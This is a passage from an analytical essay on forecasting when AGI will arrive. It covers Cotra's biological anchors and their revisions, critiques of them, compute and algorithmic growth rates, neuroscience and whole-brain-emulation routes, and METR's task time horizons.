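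She also considered three ways to estimate the training requirement that don't depend on the horizon in the same way. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's summary, and all assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network whose examples last from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
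| Genome | A network with brain-like speed but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network whose examples last from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network whose examples last from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
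| None of these | More than the anchors suggest | — | 10% |

The lifetime anchor started out much lower. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years. Cotra raised this ten-thousandfold because machines had always needed more practice than people to learn a task, and because she thought that if a million dollars' worth of computing were enough, somebody would already have done it.

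For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time over 1.2 billion years, and that the average one had the brain of a nematode worm, equivalent to a few thousand FLOP/s. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that the resulting estimate, which some readers have treated as an upper limit, leaves out the environment. To repeat evolution on a computer, we would have to simulate the animals' world as well as their brains.

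### When somebody could afford it

Cotra then combined three trends. She assumed the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to grow quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a cap of 1% of the largest economy's output.

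The medium-horizon anchor assumes that training a transformative model would take 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so the training would have cost 3 × 10¹⁷ dollars, thousands of times the world's yearly output. If the price of computation and the amount needed both halve every two and a half years, each falls about a thousandfold by 2045, and the cost drops to $300 billion. That is roughly 1% of US output, the assumed limit on spending. A budget that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years would have reached that limit by 2045, so a transformative model becomes affordable at about that time.

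With all the anchors weighted together, the model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra's own estimates were close to this. She put the chance at 15% by 2036, when Karnofsky's twenty years end, and her median was about 2050.

She told Filan that most critics argued about the weights, which she admitted were the most subjective part. The median barely changed when she gave all the anchors equal weight or used only the three based on horizon length. But the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years did change, and Open Philanthropy cared most about that chance.

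### Cotra's revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast for transformative AI considerably earlier, to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. Interpolating between her numbers gives a twenty-year probability of about 25% in 2020 and a little over 50% in 2022. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of 3.

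Her most important reason was that she had lowered her requirements for a transformative model, which had little to do with new results. In 2020 she had imagined that such a model would have to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought automating AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could quickly produce the rest. She also gave more weight to short horizons, because programming offers plenty of data and quick feedback. She had previously thought a model would have to practise learning difficult skills from scratch, with each skill counting as one long example.

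She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computing in 2020 as she had estimated. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected.

Commenters found it odd that, if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2036, Cotra's new curve implies a hazard rate of about 6% a year until 2040 but only 2% a year in the 2040s. She replied that this might be right, because spending on AI can't keep growing so fast for long. If most of the chance of success comes from growing inputs, the hazard rate should fall when their growth stops.

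Cotra has since moved her forecast even earlier, to a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032. But the new forecast is for a weaker milestone than transformative AI, so the shift only partly reflects a change in her views.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021, Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computing power is a poor guide to what an engineered mind would need. Even a fast neuron fires only about 200 times a second, so when a person recognises a face in half a second, the brain can have done no more than about 100 steps in a row. It makes up for this by having billions of neurons work at once. A chip can do a billion steps in a row, and some tasks take far fewer operations in total when done that way. A computer that does one thing at a time can always imitate many slow processors without extra operations, but the reverse isn't true.

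Yudkowsky adds that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires. This is weaker evidence, because the brain could waste energy without wasting operations.

Yudkowsky argues more broadly that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Good graphs exist only for the first. Moravec predicted the first roughly correctly but still got the date wrong. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find better methods than deep learning well before the 2050s, so he thought Cotra's median was too late.

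He does accept part of her approach. According to *Bio Anchors*, a page that collects commentary on the dispute, he thinks that Moravec was wrong to ignore training, and that the computation needed for training lies between that of a human childhood and that of all of evolution. But Cotra's median estimates for those two differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, so this agreement doesn't narrow the date much.

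Defenders of the model can reply that it never assumed an AI must work like a brain. Cotra asked how much computing power it would take to succeed by brute force with the methods of 2020, and Epoch AI describes the result as a soft upper bound on the date. A better method would bring AGI sooner. On the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that the model's main lesson depends on few of its assumptions, since AI models were likely to reach the size of a human brain for the first time within a decade or so.

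Cotra also thinks the alternatives are worse. Computing power can at least be counted, whereas people who extrapolate from how impressive AI seems have to choose what to measure. She told Filan that some critics said AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and was therefore a thousand years away, while others said it had solved vision and language and was nearly finished.

A result from 2022 makes the brain's size look like a less natural target. Researchers at DeepMind found that language models had been too large for the amount of data they were trained on, and that a smaller model, Chinchilla, could do better with more data. A commenter on Cotra's revision argued that brains may also be too large for their data. An animal can't double its experience without living twice as long, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be if experience were easier to get. In that case, a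 network much smaller than a brain could match one if it had more data.

Cotra drew the opposite conclusion from the same result. She had fixed the size of the model first, so if a model of that size needs more data, training it takes more compute and transformative AI comes later. This seems to be a fault in the method, because researchers had found a way to reach any given level of ability with less compute, and that should not by itself make AGI more distant.

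### What went wrong with the growth rates

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning and that progress had been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky was right that her median was too late. The main error was underestimating how fast effective compute would grow. Her assumptions, and those of a later version by Davidson, implied that it would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold.

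Suppose AGI needed twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest models had in 2020. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that takes 12/log₁₀ 3.6, or about 22 years. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it takes just under 12. When John Crox replaced the old growth rates in Davidson's version with measured ones, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Most of the error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied on the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, then assumed slower progress for a transformative model. She wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other part of her forecasting model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the weakness at the time, though his main complaint was that everything depended on Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of chips.

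### The anchors and the models of 2026

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 500 times what a brain does in 32 years, by Carlsmith's central estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run of late 2026 used about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though most companies no longer publish how much they use.

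Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to include the improvements since then. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling price of running AI models to estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) looks at training instead and estimates that better algorithms and data improve efficiency about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Compounded over the years since 2020, these two rates give very different totals.

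| Training run | Actual FLOP | In 2020 terms, at 3× a year | In 2020 terms, at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, mid-2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Largest run of late 2026, if the trend held | 5 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10³³ |

All four totals are above the lifetime anchor, yet the world economy is not doubling every two and a half years. This counts against the lifetime anchor, though Cotra had given it a probability of only 5%. None of the totals reaches the medium-horizon anchor, so most of her probability is still on amounts of computing that nobody has tried.

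The models' abilities suggest that the lower anchors deserve more weight than Cotra gave them. Her horizon is the time it takes a model to get feedback in training. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, which has a horizon of about a second, and then practise on longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeds at many twelve-hour tasks, so a model can do long tasks without spending most of its training on equally long examples. Astral Codex Ten argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and is still not AGI, but this confuses the horizon with the length of the tasks a model can do after training.

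If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year (fivefold from computing and threefold from software), then from 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP it would reach the short-horizon anchor in a little over a year, the medium one in about three years and the long one in five and a half. These dates are much earlier than Cotra's, but they depend on growth that may not last. The length of training runs has been growing 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. The leading companies have also grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once these companies have most of the chips, their growth will depend on how many the world makes. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with fivefold for training runs.

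### If the brain computes 100 times more

Suppose neuroscientists showed that the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s rather than 10¹⁵. Someone who thinks that AGI needs a fixed multiple of the brain's computing power should now think that it needs 100 times as much as before. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the extra wait is

log 100 / log *g* = 2/log₁₀ *g* years

| What grows | Growth per year | Delay |
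|---|---|---|
| Hardware only, doubling every four years | 1.19× | 27 years |
| Hardware only, at the rate Cotra assumed | 1.32× | 17 years |
| Hardware only, at the rate of AI chips since 2023 | 1.49× | 11.5 years |
| Computing power used in training | 5× | 2.9 years |
| Training compute, with software improving 3× a year | 15× | 1.7 years |
| Training compute, with software improving 10× a year | 50× | 1.2 years |

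The hardware rows show how much more computing the same money buys each year. A hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings. When only the hardware improves, each doubling can take four years, so the discovery causes a delay of decades. At present, companies also spend more each year and use better software, so effective compute doubles about every three months and the delay is less than two years.

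The effect on a twenty-year probability also depends on the shape of the forecast. If the discovery moves Bob's bell curve 1.7 years later, his chance of AGI by December 2046 falls from 50% to 37%. If it moves the curve 11.5 years later, his chance falls to 1%. Alice, who assumes a constant hazard rate, would go from 50% to 47% with the shorter delay and to 25% with the longer one.

For Cotra's horizon anchors, the delay is longer. She assumed that a model with 100 times the computing per second would also have 100 times the parameters. Under the rule she used, it would need 100⁰·⁸, or about 40, times as much data, so training would take about 4,000 times as much computing. Under the Chinchilla rule, data grows in proportion to parameters, so training would take 10,000 times as much. At fifteenfold annual growth, the delay would be 3.1 years under her rule and 3.4 under Chinchilla. At the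 hardware-only rate of 1.49 times a year, it would be 21 and 23 years.

The growth rate is uncertain too. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates even faster software progress than Ho does, for companies catching up to a level of ability others have already reached. But Ho warns that the growth of software and computing may not be independent. Some improvements, such as the transformer, save more computing in larger training runs, so part of the apparent software progress may come from building larger models. If so, software progress would slow whenever the growth in computing did, and a discovery about the brain would delay human-level AI by more than the current rates suggest. The hardware-only rows are the better choice for a forecaster who expects investment to collapse.

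The discovery should also matter less in 2026 than it would have in 2020, because it would not change what existing AI models can do. If the brain turned out to use 100 times as much computing as we thought, a model that already matches people at a task would be 100 times as efficient, relative to the brain, as we thought. Forecasters should therefore apply the delay only to the part of their estimate that depends on the brain. If Bob gave brain-based estimates a third of the weight and the discovery delayed them by 1.7 years, his probability would fall from 50% to about 46%.

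## What understanding the brain adds to a forecast

Neuroscientists might discover how fast the brain computes, how it acquires new skills, how much of its wiring comes from the genes, or how to copy a brain into a computer. Whether any of these discoveries should change a twenty-year probability depends on how the forecaster used facts about the brain to estimate it.

The simplest way to use the brain in a forecast is as proof that general intelligence is physically possible. Nearly everyone already accepts this, so new discoveries about the brain can't add much to the proof. They could only weaken it, by showing that thought relies on something ordinary computers can't do. In 2009, Shane Legg asked a quantum physicist about claims of this kind, and the physicist replied that they rested on assumptions almost everyone in the field thought were false.

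Engineers can also treat the brain as a design to copy, in whole or in part. New findings about the brain could then bring AGI nearer, because a working design would replace some of the breakthroughs still needed.

A third use is to measure what current AI lacks. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, 2023), Legg compared a language model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, to a person's working memory, and its trained weights to the slow learning of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. But models had nothing like the hippocampus, which lets people hear a name once and remember it the next day. Legg thought fixing this would take a change of architecture, but he saw no big obstacles. In an essay published in September 2026, Legg, Hassabis and Google's James Manyika make the brain the standard for the whole field. They define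 AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and they expect the remaining gaps to close soon (Constantin, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, 2026).

But some differences from the brain may not matter. The brain's dopamine cells seem to signal how much better or worse things are going than expected, which helps an animal judge an action by its long-run consequences. When a language model is trained on mathematics problems, the usual method just makes every step of a successful attempt more likely. In another of Patel's interviews (Patel, *Adam Marblestone*, 2025), the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone called this "a really dumb form of RL", or reinforcement learning, and found it odd that it works. Because it does, anyone who had assumed that AI needed the brain's cleverer method would have overestimated the time to AGI.

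### Legg's forecasts since 2009

Legg has been forecasting AGI for longer than almost anyone. He published his first full distribution in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), the yearly review of predictions on his blog.

| Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | 2025 |
| December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Most likely year 2025, average 2028, 90% chance between 2018 and 2036 |
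| 2011, in an interview | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| December 2011 | Human-level AGI | A log-normal curve with its peak at 2025 and its average at 2028 |
| October 2023 | A machine that can do the cognitive things people typically can | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later |
| 25 November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |

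Legg told TIME that he had predicted 2028 more than two decades earlier, but he wrote in a 2009 post that he had named 2025 for about ten years. He arrived at 2028 when he wrote down a full distribution and found that the probability he gave to the 2030s raised the average. He was also most confident in 2009, when he gave human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving between 2018 and 2036. That left very little probability for later years, whereas in 2011 he left 10% for the years after 2050.

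In 2009 he thought computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. He had spent the year learning neuroscience, and the brain looked to him like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". It builds up abstract patterns of perception and action, and underneath them it has a system for reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. Experts told him they already had a good idea of how that system worked and would understand it within ten years. That October, he gave a talk in London presenting a scenario for the early 2020s. The scenario assumed that people would by then understand the brain's reinforcement learning fairly well (Wood, 2009, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*).

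The cortex was the hard part. Legg expected detailed wiring diagrams alone to reveal little, and thought neuroscientists studying the cortex wouldn't help AGI projects much for at least five years. He guessed instead that machine-learning researchers would build something that did the cortex's job within ten years. That was a good guess, since the transformer appeared in 2017, though it was not among the methods he listed.

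He still thought neuroscience could help by providing hints. People had told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, and the brain's use of it suggested they were wrong. He argued that as such hints accumulate, the range of designs that must contain a working one "contracts exponentially". If each hint rules out half of the possible designs, ten hints leave about a thousandth of them. But we can't get a date from this without knowing how many designs there were at the start and how long it takes to try one. One reader commented that he had read a fair number of neuroscience papers and got at least one new idea from them, but no sense of when the rest would become clear.

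Another reader, Carl Shulman, asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an eighteen-year window when other well-informed people, including the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that the few he had asked roughly agreed with him, but he admitted they were probably a biased sample.

The neuroscience seems to have had almost no effect on the date. Legg's most likely year was 2025 both before and after he learned it. When Patel asked in 2023 where the forecast had come from, Legg talked about computing power and data and didn't mention the brain. He had read Kurzweil in about 2001 and concluded that both would grow exponentially for decades, making algorithms that could use them valuable. He expected that in the 2020s people would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

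Legg's 2011 curve also shows how far later evidence has moved him. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, and the average wait divided by the most likely wait equals e^(1.5σ²), where σ is the spread of that bell curve. Counted from the end of 2011 to the middle of each year, the average wait is 16.5 years and the most likely wait is 13.5, so σ is about 0.37. This puts the median in mid-2027 and the probability of AGI within twenty years of the forecast at about 76%. The curve gives a 46% chance that AGI would have arrived by late November 2026. Someone who had kept the curve and learned only that AGI had not arrived by then would give it about a 14% chance of arriving before 2028. Moving from that estimate to Legg's 65% multiplies the odds by 11.

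Some of that increase probably reflects real progress. In 2011 he suggested that AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding between them. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 come close to meeting that criterion. The rest of the increase may come from the lower bar of minimal AGI, though Constantin reports him saying in September 2026 that it was too early to declare AGI achieved.

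### A compact algorithm in the cortex

Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the brain matters much more than this. He believes language models will never become AGI, however much people add to them, because they lack an algorithm that the cortex has.

Byrnes starts his argument with the cortex's uniformity. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he thinks their connections are more or less random at birth, so nearly everything they later do is learned. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of data, much of it about other parts of the body. Very little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, all with the same brain. Byrnes concludes that there must be a fairly simple, very general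 way of learning that nobody has found yet. He expects that a single gaming graphics card will be enough to train and run an AI that uses it.

If he is right, trends in language models are little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, and it could come with almost no warning. His estimate is "probably 5 to 25 years". If we take "probably" to mean 80% and spread that probability evenly over the range, the chance of AGI within twenty years is at least 60%. So a forecaster can be as pessimistic as possible about current AI and still think AGI is likely within twenty years.

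Critics of the argument point out that a short algorithm can be very hard to find, as the propositional calculus was. Neuroscience is an old field with dozens of theories about what the six layers of the cortex do, and so far none has produced a useful program. The size of the genome limits how complicated the instructions can be, but it doesn't indicate how soon anyone will work them out.

Others think machine learning has already found most of what the cortex does. Several different network designs now perform about as well as the transformer, which suggests that the exact design matters less than scale. Byrnes's supporters can interpret the same fact as a sign that all these designs share a limitation. Models' ability to learn from little data would distinguish the two interpretations. People master a language or a trade from a tiny fraction of the text a model needs. If ordinary improvements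 to language models closed that gap, there would be much less reason to believe in a missing algorithm.

Byrnes also expects people, not language models, to discover the algorithm, with AI being about as useful for the research as a search engine. This part of his view looks weaker than it did in 2025. He used the Riemann hypothesis, then unproven despite a million-dollar prize, as an example of how a valuable problem can stay unsolved for a long time. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. Mathematics is easier to check than a theory of the cortex, but AI that can help with such a proof is a more capable research tool than a search engine.

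### Built-in rewards

Marblestone starts from Byrnes's picture of the brain, in which the cortex and some other regions learn, while older regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem come with fixed responses and determine what counts as good or bad. He shifts the emphasis to these built-in rewards, which he suspects AI researchers have neglected. Researchers usually train a model towards one mathematically simple goal, such as predicting the next word, whereas evolution may have supplied many goals, for different brain areas and different stages of childhood.

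It isn't obvious how genes could specify a reward for something our ancestors never encountered, such as the respect of a famous scientist. Byrnes proposes, as Marblestone explains to Patel, that a learned part of the brain predicts the responses of a fixed part. Suppose an ancient circuit makes you flinch at small dark things that scuttle towards you. Another region, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch a moment in advance from whatever the cortex is representing. Since the cortex has a concept of spiders, the predictor soon responds to the word "spider" as well, although the original circuit can't process words. A few crude detectors, which take up little space in the genome, can therefore attach rewards to very abstract ideas.

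Some evidence supports this division. Researchers cataloguing cell types across the mouse brain have found many more strange and specialised types in the older regions than in the cortex. That is what you would expect if the older regions had fixed circuits, because cells that must find particular partners without learning need different surface molecules to recognise each other. A region that learns can use the same few types throughout. The catalogue doesn't show what the circuits do, though, so inferring sophisticated rewards from varied cells is still a hunch, as Marblestone acknowledges.

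For a forecast, the main question is how many of the brain's rewards an AI would need. Marblestone thinks intelligence requires far fewer of them than human-like ethics and social instincts do. Babies may need an interest in faces and eye contact to learn a language, but language models learned several without it. Engineers might therefore build AGI while knowing almost nothing about the brain's rewards, and studying them may be useful mostly for making AI care about people.

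His own guess for AGI was "10-year-ish". He had no strong argument that language models would fall short, but they seemed strangely unlike the brain. He would have been more confident that AGI would arrive early if more brain-like systems had produced the same results.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

*Whole-brain emulation* would skip the search for principles by scanning a brain in enough detail to build a computer model that behaves as the original did. A successful emulation of a capable person would be AGI more or less by definition, even if nobody knew why it worked. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* lists three requirements: recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its wiring (a *connectome*), and a model that combines them.

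Anders Sandberg's 2014 simulation model estimates when brain emulation could become possible. It draws random values for the main unknowns, such as how much detail an emulation needs and how quickly computing gets cheaper, and calculates when the last requirement would be met. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of dates. Because emulation needs every requirement to be met, the chance of achieving it by a given date can be much lower than the chance of meeting any one requirement by then. If computing, scanning and neuroscience each had an independent 50% chance of being good enough within twenty years, the chance for all three would be 12.5%.

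Brain mapping has advanced a lot, but only for very small brains. These counts come from the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

| Animal | Neurons | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Mapped; models with a simulated body reproduce some behaviours |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Scanned; researchers are still checking the map |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Mapped; models reproduce the activity of some known circuits |
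| Mouse | About 70 million | Parts mapped |
| Human | About 86 billion | Tiny samples mapped |

The worm is a reason for caution, because biologists published its wiring in 1986 and forty years later no model reproduces everything the animal does. A wiring map shows which cells are connected, but not how strongly they affect each other or how the connections change when the animal learns. Work on the fly has been more encouraging. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* describes a model of the fly's whole brain that uses very simple neurons, which add up their inputs, slowly leak charge and fire at a threshold. The model has no body, but the wiring alone seems to determine a good deal of the fly's behaviour.

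Between the worm map in 1986 and the adult fly map in 2024, the number of neurons in the largest complete brain map doubled about every 4.3 years. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, so at that pace a human map would take another eighty years. Finishing it within twenty years would require the number to nearly double every year.

Costs are falling fast enough to make that conceivable. Mapping the worm cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, which is still far too much. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images, which would occupy twenty electron microscopes for about five years, and another $7–21 billion for people to correct errors in the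 tracing. Nearly all the cost is therefore human checking, which AI might do. Marblestone told Patel that E11 Bio, which his organisation supports, hopes to help bring the cost of a mouse map down to the low tens of millions. A human brain is about a thousand times bigger, so mapping one would then cost tens of billions, less than the largest AI companies spend in a year.

Emulating a brain takes more than a map of its wiring. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) considers emulations of brains with under a million neurons plausible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars, but expects physical limits on recording the activity of a whole mouse or human brain. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, large computer clusters have already run simulations that approach the size of the human brain, but with simplified biology. The parts of these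 simulations are not connected as they are in a real brain. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which announces a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain, calls modelling the human brain "out of reach". A probability of a few percent seems reasonable for human brain emulation within twenty years, unless AI takes over most of the research.

### Four possible discoveries

Suppose a forecaster named Dave is estimating the chance of reaching AGI within twenty years by studying or copying the brain (the *brain route*). He gives emulation a 2% chance. He also gives a 30% probability to Byrnes's view that the cortex has a compact general algorithm and, if that view is right, a 10% chance that somebody finds the algorithm in time. His total for the brain route is 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 5%.

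**Neurons compute more than previously thought.** This finding would help show whether simple model neurons are good enough for emulation or a copy needs the chemistry inside each cell. If it halved Dave's 2% estimate for emulation, his estimate for the brain route would fall to 4%. His estimate for machine learning would change little, except that any part based on the brain's computing power would move one to three years later.

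**The cortex uses one learning rule.** This finding would help distinguish two hypotheses. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the view that the brain is a messy collection of evolved modules, each with its own methods, with the view that a single general method learns nearly everything. The second view goes back to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has much the same structure throughout. If Dave thinks the finding has a probability of 0.7 if Byrnes's view is right and 0.2 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 3.5. His probability for that view then rises from 30% to 60%, and his probability for the brain route rises to 8%.

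What the rule was would matter even more. If it were a rough version of *backpropagation*, the method that already trains artificial networks, engineers would have little to copy, and Dave should raise his estimate for machine learning instead. If it were a new rule that learned from much less data, engineers would have a reason to build it at once.

**Innate circuits are intricate.** If general intelligence depends on these circuits, engineers have many things to rediscover and AGI is further away. If the circuits mostly deal with spiders, food and mating, their intricacy hardly matters. Both hypotheses predict intricate circuits, and catalogues of cell types have already revealed much of that intricacy, so Dave should stay close to 5%. Comparing the circuits of several mammals, as Marblestone plans to do, would be more informative. If species that are better at general learning had more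 elaborate built-in rewards as well as a bigger cortex, that would be evidence that AGI is further away.

**A small animal's brain is fully emulated.** This would show that a scan contains enough information to reproduce an animal's behaviour, provided the model does things that its builders didn't adjust it to do. Success would raise the forecast only slightly, because people already expect it. If human emulation is going to arrive within twenty years, a fly emulation almost certainly has to come first, say with a probability of 0.98 by 2036. But even if human emulation isn't going to arrive in that time, a fly emulation might well come by 2036, say with a probability of 0.6. Success would therefore raise Dave's 2% for human emulation only to about 3%, while failure would lower it to 0.1%. A complete map that nobody could turn into a working fly would change the forecast more than a successful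 emulation would.

### Two routes to AGI

The effect of these discoveries on the overall estimate depends on how likely AGI is without them. Let *b* be the chance that the brain route succeeds within twenty years and *m* the chance that ordinary machine learning does. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*)

| News about the brain | Brain route | Total if machine learning is at 20% | Total if machine learning is at 80% |
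|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 24% | 81% |
| Neurons compute more than thought | 4% | 23% | 81% |
| The cortex uses one learning rule | 8% | 26% | 82% |
| A fly's brain is fully emulated | 6% | 25% | 81% |
| A breakthrough that makes the brain route four times as likely | 20% | 36% | 84% |

The breakthrough adds 12 percentage points when the probability for machine learning is 20%, but only 3 when it is 80%. An increase in *b* raises the total by that increase multiplied by 1 − *m*, because the brain route makes a difference only if machine learning fails. This is why neuroscience deserved more attention from forecasters in 2009 than it does now. It also means two people can rightly react differently to the same paper. Byrnes gives language models almost no chance, so a 15-point rise in *b* would raise his total by nearly 15 points.

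The routes are not independent, though, most obviously because ideas pass between them. A breakthrough big enough to lift the brain route to 20% would probably be a working program, perhaps a model of the cortex that learned a language from as little speech as a child hears. AI companies would start using it within weeks. If that raised machine learning from 20% to 30%, the total would be 44% instead of 36%. If it raised machine learning from 80% to 85%, the total would be 88% instead of 84%, and the breakthrough would raise the total by 7 points rather than 3.

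So far, ideas seem to have moved mostly from AI to neuroscience. Marblestone agreed with Patel that many of the best theories of the brain began as AI methods. Artificial networks trained to classify photographs predicted activity in the visual cortex better than neuroscientists' own models, and Richard Sutton developed a method of learning from reward before researchers recognised something similar in dopamine cells. If this continues, discoveries about the brain will often confirm methods engineers already use. Such discoveries would make a forecaster more confident in machine learning without adding any new technique.

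AI also speeds up brain research by doing much of the tracing in brain maps, so the brain route is more likely to succeed when machine learning is going well and AGI may not need it. If machine learning has an 80% chance of success and the brain route has 20%, the total is 80% if the brain route succeeds only when machine learning does, and 100% if it succeeds only when machine learning fails. A war or a collapse in investment would hurt both routes, which pushes the total down towards 80%. But if language models stopped improving because they lacked something the brain has, money and researchers would probably move to neuroscience, which pushes it up.

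A forecaster can avoid assuming independence by asking a different question. If *c* is the chance that the brain route succeeds given that machine learning has failed, the total is exactly

*m* + (1 − *m*)*c*

Someone who gives machine learning an 80% chance of producing AGI within twenty years, and thinks that *c* is 5%, gets a total of 81%, as before. But *c* applies only if twenty more years of machine learning don't produce AGI, and its value depends on why they don't. If governments banned large training runs, AI could still help to map brains, and *c* might be higher than 5%. If AI stopped improving, brain mapping would lose its most useful tool, and *c* might be lower.

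Timing also limits what neuroscience can contribute. Marblestone thinks mapping several mammals' brains within ten years would take a concerted effort costing billions of dollars, and he accepts that the work will make little difference if AGI arrives around 2027. Some people now want emulation for another reason, hoping that emulated people could supply trustworthy human thinking while AI becomes more powerful than we are. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines this hope, which would require emulation to arrive in time to help with AGI, whether or not it arrives first.

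## Forecasts from trends in AI capability

Many forecasters now pay less attention to the brain than to how fast AI itself is improving. They choose a measure of capability, fit a curve to its past values, decide which value would count as the milestone, and read off the date at which the curve gets there. If the measure doubles at a steady rate, the wait is

doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

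The present value and the past doubling time come from data, but the threshold and the assumption that the doubling time will stay the same are largely matters of judgement.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and is used as a measure of difficulty. The AI itself usually finishes several times faster.

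METR hires professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the curve has the form

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^β

where β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. By Huxiu's figures, GPT-6 Astra succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks and 80% of 70-minute ones. The odds are 1 and 4, and the lengths differ by a factor of about ten, so β is about 0.6. The same curve would give Astra a 20% chance on a task of about 120 hours.

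The average success rate doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The newsletter Understanding AI lists the horizons of successive models: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled 7.5 times in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, or once every 4.7 months. The doubling time depends on the starting date. After enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those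 since 2024.

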